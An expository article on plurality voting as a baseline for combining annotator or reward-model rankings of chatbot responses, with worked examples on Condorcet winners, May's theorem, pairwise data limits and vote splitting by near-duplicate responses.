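# Plurality voting as a baseline for aggregating preference data, and what happens when many candidates are alike

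## Candidates, ballots and the plurality count

Under plurality voting, each voter names one favourite and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. The rule is often called first-past-the-post. Britain uses it to elect the House of Commons, and most US states use it for most of their elections. Artificial intelligence researchers also use it to choose one of a chatbot's possible answers when several people, or several models standing in for people, disagree about which is best.

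In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chatbots, annotators judge sample outputs, developers fit a reward model (a program that gives each output a numerical score) to those judgements, and further training pushes the chatbot towards outputs that score well. When annotators want different things, their conflicting judgements have to be combined into a single score. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should deliberately choose a method for doing this, such as a voting rule, from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision.

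### From a prompt to a winner

A user sends a message, called the prompt, and a language model generates several possible replies. Each reply is a candidate, and together the candidates form the slate. The voters are annotators, or a jury of reward models that each imitate one annotator. Every voter ranks the slate from best to worst, without ties, and these rankings together form the profile. A voting rule takes the profile as input and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie.

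In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) runs this chain when the chatbot answers, so the user receives the response the jury elected. The vote can also come much earlier. In one scheme that Conitzer and colleagues propose, a jury ranks sample responses, a rule merges the rankings into one, and developers fit the reward model to the merged ranking, so the election shapes the training data and the user never sees its winner.

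Suppose a user writes that his brother wants to borrow a large sum, and asks for advice. Response A advises him to lend the money under a signed agreement. Response B advises him to refuse. Response C suggests offering a smaller amount that he could afford to lose. One hundred annotators rank the three responses as follows.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | C | B |
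| 40 | B | C | A |
| 15 | C | A | B |

### Plurality and majority

The plurality count plu(x) is the number of voters who rank candidate x first. Plurality elects the candidate with the largest count. In the table, plu(A) = 45, plu(B) = 40 and plu(C) = 15, so A wins and the user reads that he should lend the money and get a signature.

A has a plurality, meaning more first choices than any other candidate, but not a majority, which would take more than half of the voters, here at least 51. With two candidates and no tie, the distinction disappears, because whoever has more votes also has more than half. With more candidates, a smaller share can be enough to win. Among 100 voters, 34 first choices can win with three candidates, and 11 can win with ten. One could require a majority, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that many elections would then produce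 no winner. This is a problem for a chatbot, which has to reply even when no candidate has a majority.

We can also use the same ballots to compare candidates two at a time. To compare A with B, we remove C from every ranking and count how many voters prefer each.

| Contest | Ballots that decide it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45 + 15 for A, 40 for B | A wins 60 to 40 |
| C against A | 40 + 15 for C, 45 for A | C wins 55 to 45 |
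| C against B | 45 + 15 for C, 40 for B | C wins 60 to 40 |

C beats both A and B in pairwise majority contests. A candidate that wins every such contest is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such a candidate should be elected. B loses both of its contests, so it is the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects A, which avoids the Condorcet loser but misses the Condorcet winner, since C finishes last with 15 votes. No annotator ranks C last, but this doesn't affect the result because plurality counts only first choices.

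Rankings below first place don't affect the plurality count. Suppose the 15 annotators who favour C had ranked B second and A third. The first choices stay at 45, 40 and 15, and A still wins. But B would now beat A head to head by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45 as before. A would lose to both rivals, so plurality would elect the Condorcet loser. Jean-Charles de Borda described this failure in 1784. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with 21 voters, 8 of whom rank one candidate first while the other 13 rank that candidate last. Those 13 split their first choices 7 to 6 between two rivals, so the candidate they rank last wins with 8 votes.

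If C's supporters instead keep their original rankings and the 45 supporters of A rank B second rather than C, then A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 85 to 15, and C beats A by 55 to 45. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. All three sets of rankings produce the same plurality count of 45, 40 and 15, so someone who saw only the first choices could not tell which set the voters held.

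So far we have assumed that voters name their true favourite, but plurality gives some of them a reason not to. The 40 supporters of B in the original table get their least preferred response. If 31 of them named C as their favourite, C would beat A by 46 votes to 45, a result all 40 would prefer. Annotators probably do not reason this way, since few of them know how the others are voting, but Conitzer and colleagues list strategic feedback among the problems a designer has to consider.

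### What annotators actually provide

Most AI developers don't collect full rankings and usually use pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that even when annotators rank more than two responses, developers often convert the ranking into pairs. A ranking of three responses becomes three pairs, and a ranking of ten becomes 45.

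This conversion can make a plurality count impossible, because the first choices may not be recoverable once the pairs from many annotators are pooled without a record of who made which comparison. In the 100-annotator election, ten of the annotators who rank A, C, B could switch to C, A, B while ten of those who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. Ten votes would move each way between A and C and cancel, and the other two contests would not change. The pooled pairs would therefore be the same, even though A would have lost ten first choices to C. The votes also cancel if forty annotators on each side switch.

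| Ranking | Original profile | Ten swaps on each side | Forty swaps on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Plurality winner | A, with 45 | B, with 40 | C, with 55 |

Every column yields the same pairwise results (60 to 40, 55 to 45 and 60 to 40), but each has a different plurality winner. Any of the three responses could therefore win the plurality count given the same pooled comparisons.

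Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) prove a more general result in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*. Suppose a researcher can ask voters to rank any subset of m candidates that leaves out at least one. Even knowing exactly how the whole population ranks every subset of m − 1 candidates does not always determine the plurality winner. In the worst case, no procedure, even a randomised one, can do better than picking a candidate at random. This is because the researcher cannot link a voter's separate answers. If an annotator compares all three pairs of three candidates under one identifier and answers consistently, the answers amount to a ranking.

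A best-of-K choice avoids the difficulty, because the annotator sees all K responses and picks one, which is a plurality ballot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of such choices in which annotators also explain their pick for 44% of the comparisons. But an election needs many voters on the same question, and preference datasets have seldom had them. The paper describes Community Alignment as the first to include prompts that several annotators share, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Ten voters are still very few, since one annotator's change of mind shifts a candidate's share by ten percentage points.

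The remaining option is to compute the rankings. Freedman fits a personal reward model to each annotator's pairwise comparisons. The models share a small set of features, but each annotator has their own weights. In the demonstration, the features are six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority. A response's score is the weighted sum of its features, and sorting the slate by score gives that juror's ballot. This method needs few comparisons per person, and a juror can rank responses that the human annotator has never seen.

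Such ballots are estimates, however. Freedman tested the fitted models on simulated annotators whose true weights were known, and the models put between 86% and 91% of response pairs in the right order, depending on the group of annotators. A reversed pair affects the plurality count only when it changes a ballot's first choice, which moves a whole vote to another response. Real annotators may well be harder to imitate, since their values need not be a weighted sum of six features.

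### Clones and approximate clones

A language model that produces a slate will often give the same answer more than once in different words. The slate might include response A, "Lend him the money, but put the terms in writing and both sign", and response A′, "It's fine to lend it, as long as you write the terms down and you both sign." If annotators treat the two as one answer, they will rank them next to each other, and supporters of lending may split their first choices between them.

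Social choice theory calls such candidates clones, a strict term that goes back to work by Nicolaus Tideman in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Voters may order the clones differently, so half of the annotators may prefer A and half A′. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on a voting rule of that name, adds that a set of clones must have at least two members and leave out at least one candidate, since otherwise the whole slate would always qualify.

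Two candidates are no longer clones if even one voter ranks another candidate between them. Suppose seven annotators find A′ too chatty and rank A, C, A′, B. The paraphrases A and A′ are then not clones, though few people would say their relation had changed much. Approximate clones are candidates that are nearly alike in content, though some voters may rank another candidate between them.

The closeness of two candidates can be measured from the ballots or from the texts. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two measures based on the ballots. The deletion measure is the share of voters that must be removed to make the pair strict clones, here 7 out of 100, or 0.07. The swap measure is the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates needed per voter to make the pair adjacent on every ballot. It is also 0.07 here, because each of the seven ballots needs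 one swap. If those seven voters had instead ranked A first and A′ last, below both C and B, the deletion measure would stay at 0.07 but the swap measure would double to 0.14.

Measures based on the texts start from a distance between responses, usually computed from embeddings, which are a language model's numerical representations of text. Two responses are approximate clones if the distance between them is small enough. Halpern, Micha and colleagues follow this approach and accept that the results depend on the choice of distance, which has to be justified.

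The two approaches can give very different results, as they do in the election of 100 annotators before anyone adds a paraphrase. No annotator ranks B between A and C, so A and C are clones by the strict definition. Yet lending a large sum under contract and offering a smaller sum that one can afford to lose are different pieces of advice, and 55 of the 100 annotators prefer the smaller sum. Any sensible measure of distance between texts would treat A and A′ as copies, but not A and C.

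Part of the trouble is that the slate is small, and no two of three candidates can be ranked far apart. Delemazure proves that the deletion measure, averaged over all pairs, is always (m − 2)/m for a slate of m candidates. With three candidates the average is one third, however people vote. In the example, the values are 0 for A and C, 0.15 for B and C, and 0.85 for A and B, which average one third. With ten candidates the average rises to 0.8, and if nearly every voter keeps a pair together, that is much better evidence that the two share an answer than it would be with three.

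## Why experiments use plurality as the baseline

A baseline is a simple method that researchers run alongside a more elaborate one to see how much the elaborate one improves on it. Freedman expects a language model to produce clusters of similar responses, so the main rule for her jury is instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to their next choices. She also runs the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, and Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate that wins the most pairwise contests. She includes plurality "as a simple baseline" and doesn't justify that choice beyond calling the rule familiar, but there are several reasons for it, some much better than others.

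### A short ballot and a quick count

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the count takes one addition per ballot. Plurality also needs a way to break ties. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026), a benchmark that covers plurality and four other rules, uses a priority order among the candidates, fixed in advance.

Plurality's fast count is a weak reason to use it as the baseline. With 100 annotators and ten responses, Copeland's rule needs 45 pairwise contests and so 4,500 comparisons, which a computer makes almost instantly. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, point out that running the models takes far more computation than processing their ballots.

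The short ballot matters more, because a voter who has to give only one name has fewer ways to spoil it. Zhao and colleagues asked ten copies of a model to rank every answer to a multiple-choice question, and kept the question only if all ten returned a complete ranking in the right format. GPT-4 did this for 5,572 of 5,700 questions from one test, but Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, did it for only 1,946. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

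People also struggle with long lists of candidates. Halpern and colleagues cite experiments in which voters choosing among six candidates rather than three put less effort into learning the candidates' positions and relied more on arbitrary rules of thumb. Plurality doesn't remove this difficulty, because an annotator who picks a favourite from six responses still has to read all six, even though they write down less than one who ranks them.

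A plurality count can also stop early. *EMS* (2026) proposes having models vote one after another until the remaining votes are no longer needed. With nine models, five identical answers settle the result, so the other four don't need to run.

### May's theorem

With two candidates, plurality is the same as majority rule, which has a strong theoretical defence. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions.

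Suppose n voters choose between x and y. Write Dᵢ = 1 if voter i prefers x, −1 if voter i prefers y, and 0 if voter i is indifferent. A rule f takes the list (D₁, …, Dₙ) and returns 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins and 0 for a tie. The conditions are:

- **Decisiveness:** f returns exactly one of these three results for every possible list of votes.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if voters exchange their votes with one another.
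- **Neutrality:** if every voter reverses their preference, the result reverses as well, so f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- **Positive responsiveness:** if x wins or ties and one voter then moves towards x, while nobody else changes, x wins outright.

May's theorem states that f meets all four conditions if and only if it selects whichever of x and y more voters prefer and returns a tie when equal numbers prefer each.

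We can follow the proof with the 100 annotators choosing between A, lending the money under a signed agreement, and B, refusing. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the annotators split 50 to 50 and the rule elects A. If they all reverse their votes, B must win by neutrality. But the split is still 50 to 50, so A must win, which is a contradiction. An even split must therefore be a tie. If one annotator then switches from B to A, A wins 51 to 49 by positive responsiveness. Nine more switches bring the count to 60 to 40, the actual result, and A still wins after each one. The same steps work for any lead by either option.

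*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a presentation named after May's paper, gives four rules, each of which breaks one condition and meets the other three. A rule that counts one annotator's vote twice is not anonymous. A rule under which A wins only with more than twice as many votes as B is not neutral, and it would elect B here even though 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A. A rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees is not positively responsive, because if one annotator switches sides at 50 to 50, the tie remains. A rule that adopts both candidates when they have equal votes is not decisive.

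Neutrality is the condition a developer is most likely to dispute. It seems reasonable to require more than a bare majority before a chatbot gives risky advice, and anyone who wants that has a reason to reject simple majority rule even between two responses.

### Three or more candidates

May thought the two-candidate case was enough, because a group's choice from a larger set could be built from its choices between pairs. In the passage that Hansen quotes, Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work founded modern social choice theory, replies that this works only if the pairwise choices are transitive. If they form a cycle, they don't determine what the group should choose from the whole slate. Arrow adds that many rules meet May's conditions when there are more than two candidates, including plurality and rank-order summation, the family the Borda count belongs to. May's theorem therefore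 gives no reason to prefer plurality to the Borda count when the slate has three responses.

Goodin and List (2006) show in *A conditional defense of plurality rule* that plurality is the only rule that meets May's conditions when each voter can cast only one vote for one of many candidates. The defence depends on this restriction. They also describe a setting in which voters provide more information, where a similar argument supports approval voting, which lets each voter endorse several candidates.

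This result applies directly to a dataset that records only which response each annotator picked from a slate. Anyone who accepts May's conditions should count such picks by plurality. But Freedman's jurors rank every response, so the result doesn't cover them, and a plurality count discards most of the information in their rankings. Plurality is therefore unlikely to be the best rule in her setting, but it is still a useful comparison because its winner is the response a developer would get by asking the same jurors only for their favourites.

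Plurality also keeps some desirable properties however many candidates there are. It always elects any response that a majority ranks first, because if one response has 51 of 100 first choices, the others have at most 49 between them. It is also monotone, meaning that a winner cannot lose because some voters rank it higher. Ranking the winner higher on a ballot either leaves that ballot's first choice unchanged or moves its vote from a rival to the winner.

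Plurality is also consistent, meaning that if two separate electorates elect the same candidate, so does the combined electorate. Suppose a developer recruits the 100 annotators in two batches of 50. In the first batch, A gets 23 first choices, B gets 20 and C gets 7. In the second, A gets 22, B gets 20 and C gets 8. A wins both batches and must also win the total, 45 to 40 to 15, because the counts add up.

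Plurality has all three properties, while three other rules in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues each lack at least one. The Borda count can fail to elect a majority favourite. Instant runoff is neither monotone nor consistent. Ranked pairs, which builds a ranking from the largest pairwise majorities, is not consistent.

However, plurality can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, as it does with C in the 100-annotator election. It also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the choice between two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two. With all three candidates on the slate, A wins. If we remove B, which lost, its 40 supporters vote for C, their second choice, and C beats A by 55 to 45.

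The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the violation doesn't count against plurality in particular. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet this requirement and a few other basic ones unless a single voter dictates the result. Plurality can also fail to elect the Condorcet winner, which counts more against it because ranked pairs and Copeland's rule always elect that candidate when there is one.

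### How widely developers use it

Researchers also choose baselines that represent current practice. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in which several language models work together, and sorted them by how each group reaches a decision.

| Decision method | Systems |
|---|---|
| Dictatorial: one agent decides, often after hearing the others | 23 |
| No group decision, or none specified | 15 |
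| Plurality and its variants | 13 |
| Utilitarian: the option with the highest total utility wins | 1 |

Thirteen systems, a quarter of those surveyed, fall under plurality, but Zhao and colleagues count absolute majority and unanimous consensus as variants of it. Five of the 13 required consensus, three followed the rules of a game such as Werewolf, and one simulated the US Supreme Court with nine agents. Only four are labelled "relative majority", which is plurality in the strict sense. Every surveyed system that held a vote used plurality or one of these variants, and none used ranked ballots, as in the Borda count or instant runoff.

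The survey is now a piece of history, since 40 of the 52 systems date from 2023 and the other 12 from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. More recent papers do suggest that the rule is still common, although they usually call it majority voting. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) lists it among the most straightforward ways to combine the outputs of several models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls it "a standard aggregator" and defines it, for N agents with answers y₁, …, y_N, as

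ŷ = argmax_y Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y].

The bracket equals 1 when agent i gave answer y and 0 otherwise, so the formula returns the most frequent answer. If ten agents split 4, 3 and 3, the answer with four votes wins without a majority, so this "majority vote" is a plurality vote.

Most of this work concerns questions that have a correct answer, which is a further reason to start from plurality. The Condorcet jury theorem states that if agents err independently and each is right with the same probability p > 1/2, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With three such agents, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

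Language models rarely make mistakes independently, however, because they share much of their training data and may influence one another in discussion. If the three agents always made the same mistakes, their vote would be right 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone. For this reason, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the simple vote, which treats all answers equally, as a baseline and tests whether rules that account for differences and correlations between the models do better. The jury theorem doesn't apply to the question of whether to lend money to a brother, because annotators can disagree about that without anyone being mistaken.

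### Why pairwise totals are not enough

To count a plurality vote, a researcher needs every voter's first choice from the same full list of candidates. Pairwise totals cannot replace these first choices, as we saw from the swaps among the 100 annotators, and an example with only two voters and three candidates is enough to prove it.

| | Ballots (a, b, c) and (c, b, a) | Ballots (b, a, c) and (c, a, b) |
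|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| a against c | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| b against c | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| First choices | a 1, b 0, c 1 | a 0, b 1, c 1 |

The ballots on the right are those on the left with a and b swapped. Since a and b are next to each other on both ballots, the swap doesn't move either of them past c. One voter changes from preferring a to preferring b and the other does the opposite, so the number of voters who prefer each stays the same. But a and b are at the top of one ballot and the bottom of the other, so the swap changes only one voter's first choice.

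So far both elections end in a tie that includes c. To get different winners, we can add the same two ballots, (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), to each election. The pairwise totals still match, with a and b tied at 2 to 2 and each beating c by 3 to 1. On the left, a now has two first choices, while b and c have one each, so a wins. On the right, b has two and wins. No procedure that uses only the pairwise totals can pick the plurality winner in both elections, because its input is the same each time.

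The same kind of exchange can also leave larger comparisons unchanged. For four candidates, the construction in Halpern and colleagues' general proof gives an election with eight voters. One voter submits each of the rankings (a, b, c, d), (a, b, d, c), (c, d, a, b) and (d, c, a, b), and two voters submit each of (c, b, a, d) and (d, b, a, c). Swapping a and b on all eight ballots leaves the frequency of every ranking of any three candidates unchanged, but it gives a's two first-choice votes to b, which had none.

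Halpern and colleagues also prove that instant runoff has the same limitation, but the Borda count does not. A candidate's Borda score is the number of times voters place it above another candidate, which is the sum of its pairwise totals. Copeland's rule also needs only the pairwise totals. If an ordinary dataset of pooled comparisons covers every pair, a developer can therefore use it to compute these two more elaborate rules, but has to collect new data to compute plurality.

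### Majority labels on single pairs

People often confuse plurality over a slate with another use of majority voting in preference data. When several annotators compare the same two responses, a developer may keep only the label that most of them chose. For that one pair, the majority label is also the plurality winner, and May's theorem applies. But labeling every pair in a slate this way isn't the same as holding a plurality vote over the slate.

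In the 100-annotator election, C wins both of its comparisons, so a developer who used Copeland's rule, which chooses the response with the most pairwise wins, would pick C. Plurality picks A from the same annotators. The labels also don't record margins, so a 55 to 45 win and a 100 to 0 win get the same label.

Labels can also form a cycle, the case that Arrow raised against May. This would happen if A's supporters ranked B second, but plurality would still elect A. When a paper reports a "majority vote", the reader therefore has to check whether the annotators voted on the whole slate or on one pair at a time.

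### Interpreting a difference from the baseline

A comparison with plurality is informative only if both rules use the same voters and the same candidates. Freedman ensures this by collecting complete rankings and counting each voter's top choice as the plurality vote. If Copeland's rule then elects a different response, the difference must come from the lower ranks, which are the only information it uses that plurality ignores. In the running election, the winner changes from A to C because the 40 supporters of B rank C above A.

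If the two rules agreed on nearly every slate, a developer could reasonably stop collecting rankings and ask only for favourites. That finding would hold for slates like those tested, but might fail on slates with many more responses that resemble each other.

A difference between the rules doesn't show which winner is better. In the same 100 ballots, 45 annotators chose A and only 15 chose C, but 55 prefer C to A and nobody ranks C last. Zhao and colleagues could check each winner against an answer key because they used multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that many group decisions have no absolute right or wrong. There is no answer key for the brother's loan, so replacing A with C would change the user's advice without showing that it had improved.

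## How similar responses split the vote

When a slate contains the same answer more than once, plurality can elect a different answer even though no annotator has changed their mind.

### Why slates contain near-duplicates

Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model concentrates its probability on a few answers and styles. When a developer samples a whole slate from one model, the same answer can therefore appear several times, sometimes at greater length or with its reasons reordered. The number of versions on the slate depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people prefer. A developer can often find and merge exact copies, but responses that differ by a few words are harder to catch.

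Conitzer and colleagues compare this with a group choosing where to have dinner. A Chinese restaurant has 52% support and an Indian one has 48%, until someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins. They concede that restaurants are rarely clones, but expect very similar responses to be common from a chatbot. They give no measurements, though later work provides some.

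In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They compared pairs of responses using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is close to 1 when the embeddings are nearly the same. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Mixing models would not remove the overlap, since responses from different models still had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

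These scores probably overstate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible replies to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will always look alike compared with replies to unrelated requests. A fairer comparison uses replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, near the low end of the averages between different models. Depending on how the researchers identified ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Neither paper measured how often people would repeat one another on the same requests.

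Supporters split their votes between responses that give the same answer, so for an election it is more useful to count ideas than to measure similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, and in 90.2% of the 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. Time is an unusually repetitive topic. Over twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for about 39% of responses. If a developer drew responses at random from a pool with that share, a slate of four would contain the most common idea at least twice about half of the time, and a slate of ten would do so about 95% of the time. Advice about a loan might be more or less repetitive than metaphors.

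*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts distinct answers from single models. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), a model responds to each prompt ten times and a classifier groups the equivalent responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an average of 1.94 distinct answers and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.04. If ten responses contain only two distinct answers, at least five of them give the same answer. Both models are now old, but the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested still averaged a similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model, much like the models in *Artificial Hivemind*.

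Some of the repetition comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that fine-tuning on example answers preserved diversity, while direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, reduced it. Afterwards, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the answers all had the same meaning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked for choices spread evenly over several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option.

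*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) warns that this does not always hold. Some models vary more than the data they are meant to match, and the stage of training that reduces diversity differs between model families. It also attributes the loss of diversity partly to the preference data, because annotators tend to favour responses that were already likely under the base model, before such training, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

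Vote splitting matters when the slate contains at least two answers and one of them appears in more versions than the other. If every response gives the same answer, the user gets the same advice whichever wording wins. This may be the right outcome for a TruthfulQA question, which has a correct answer.

### The 100 annotators with a paraphrase added

Suppose the slate contains response A in two wordings, A1 and A2, which both advise the user to lend his brother the money under a signed agreement. B still advises him to refuse, and C still suggests a smaller amount. The annotators' opinions of the three kinds of advice haven't changed. Of A's 45 supporters, 23 prefer A1's wording and 22 prefer A2's.

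| Annotators | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A1 | A2 | C | B |
| 22 | A2 | A1 | C | B |
| 40 | B | C | A1 or A2 | the other wording |
| 15 | C | A1 or A2 | the other wording | B |

B now wins with 40 first choices, against 23 for A1, 22 for A2 and 15 for C. Adding the paraphrase has changed the advice the user sees from lending his brother the money to refusing. Yet B loses head-to-head against each of the other candidates by 60 to 40, because the 45 supporters of lending and the 15 supporters of C all rank B last. B was also the Condorcet loser in the original election, but it finished second.

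Either wording would have won with 45 votes if the other had not been a candidate. Delemazure calls this a mutual spoiler effect, since each wording prevents the other from winning.

How evenly do the supporters have to divide for this to happen? Let s be the number of voters whose first choice is some version of a position, and let q be the fraction of them who choose its most popular version. That version beats a rival with t first choices only if

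s × q > t.

In this election s is 45 and t is 40, so q must exceed 40/45, or about 0.89, which means A1 needs at least 41 of the 45 votes. If five supporters of lending prefer A2, A1 ties with B, and if six do, B wins. With two versions q is always at least one half, so a position is certain to win despite duplication only if it has more than twice its rival's support.

If the rival's votes are split too, t is the count for its most popular version. For example, if B also came in two wordings with 20 supporters each, A1 would win with 23. Plurality therefore goes wrong when some answers have more versions than others, as expected when a model writes some answers more often than others.

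Suppose a slate of ten contains six wordings of A, three of B and one of C, and that each answer's supporters divide as evenly as possible among its versions. No version of A gets more than 8 votes and no version of B more than 14, so C wins with 15. C wins only because the model wrote it once, though some would welcome the result because C is the Condorcet winner. When supporters divide evenly, plurality elects the answer with the most supporters per version, so repeating an answer puts it at a disadvantage.

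A1 and A2 don't have to be strict clones to split the vote, since the count stays the same if some annotators rank C between the two wordings.

A similar split may have decided the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) recount in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Zimmerman got 95,519 votes and Dunne 86,923, and the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677. Zimmerman needed about 64% of his and Dunne's combined vote to beat Martin, but he got 52%. These totals don't record second choices, however. If Dunne had withdrawn and all his voters had chosen either Zimmerman or Martin, Zimmerman would have needed just over 62% of them to win.

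### Independence of clones

In 1987 Tideman proposed a requirement that rules out such reversals, which he called independence of clones. Suppose we remove one member of a set of clones from every ballot. In the form that Berker and colleagues give, the requirement has two parts:

- Some member of the set wins before the removal if and only if some remaining member wins after it.
- Each candidate outside the set wins before the removal if and only if that candidate wins after it.

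A rule is independent of clones if both parts hold for every profile, every set of clones and every member we might remove. Under such a rule, a political party that doesn't mind which of its candidates wins doesn't have to worry about how many it puts forward.

The requirement covers every profile, so one counterexample shows that a rule fails it. The election with A1 and A2 is one for plurality. A1 and A2 are clones because no annotator ranks B or C between them. B wins when both are on the slate. If we remove A2, its 22 supporters vote for A1, which then wins with 45 votes to B's 40 and C's 15. This violates the first part of the requirement, because a clone now wins where neither did before, and the second part, because B, a candidate outside the clone set, no longer wins. The Borda count also fails the requirement, but under Borda extra clones can help a position instead of hurting it.

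C was already a clone of A, so A1, A2 and C also form a set of clones. This larger set has 60 first choices against B's 40, so its most popular member needs more than two thirds of the 60 to beat B. In the original election A had 45, or 75%, which was enough. After the paraphrase is added, A1 has only 23, or 38%. The annotators who would rather not tell the user to refuse outright are still a majority, but they lose the election because the paraphrase splits their vote.

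Independence of clones doesn't specify which clone should win. The choice hardly matters between two paraphrases, but it matters between A1 and C, because the user would lend a different amount. Berker and colleagues study composition consistency, a stronger requirement that also covers the choice among clones. Suppose we treat each set of clones as a single candidate, use a rule to pick a set, and then use the same rule to pick a member of that set. The rule is composition-consistent if this always gives the same result as applying it directly to the whole slate.

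Strict clones are rare when there are many voters. Delemazure examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where parties often put up several candidates for the same seats, and didn't find a single pair. A rule that is also independent of approximate clones would therefore be useful, but Delemazure proves that no rule can fully achieve this if it follows the majority whenever there are two candidates.

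| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | a | b | c |
| 50 | c | b | a |
| 1 | a | c | b |

Here b and c are strict clones, and a and b would be too if not for one voter. If the rule elects a and we remove it, its near-clone b should win, but c beats b by 51 to 50. If the rule elects b and we remove it, its clone c should win, but a beats c by 51 to 50. If the rule elects c and we remove it, its clone b should win, but a beats b by 51 to 50. The rule therefore fails whichever candidate it elects. A larger electorate doesn't help, because the one voter who keeps a and b from being clones can be as small a share of it as we like.

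Other voting rules are also sensitive to approximate clones, so plurality's failure with strict clones is a better reason to criticise it. Instant runoff and several other rules avoid that failure.

### What determines how the votes divide

The reversal in the 100-annotator election depends on q, the share of lending's supporters who choose the more popular wording. For a jury of reward models, q does not matter less as the two wordings become more alike.

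We can write the weighted sum by which Freedman's jurors rank responses as w·φ, where w lists the juror's weights and φ the response's feature scores. If A1 and A2 have feature scores φ₁ and φ₂, a juror prefers A1 when

w·(φ₁ − φ₂) > 0.

The share of jurors who prefer A1 is therefore the probability that this product is positive for a randomly chosen juror. If we make the difference between the wordings a hundred times smaller, the product also becomes a hundred times smaller but keeps its sign, so every juror makes the same choice as before. Two wordings that a reader could barely tell apart can divide a jury just as evenly as two that differ plainly, as long as they differ in the same direction.

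The direction of the difference between A1 and A2 can greatly affect how the vote splits. In Freedman's simulation, the twentieth-century traditionalists give care and authority the same average weight, 0.8. Suppose A1 scores slightly higher than A2 on care and lower on authority by the same amount. Each juror then prefers A1 if they give care more weight than authority, as about half of this group do. If lending's supporters resembled this group, they would split about evenly between A1 and A2, and B would win.

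Her sixteenth-century traditionalists have average weights of 0.5 on care and 1.2 on authority. If individual weights vary independently around these averages with her standard deviation of 0.3, about 95% of the group would prefer A2. Supporters like these would give A2 about 43 votes, enough to beat B's 40.

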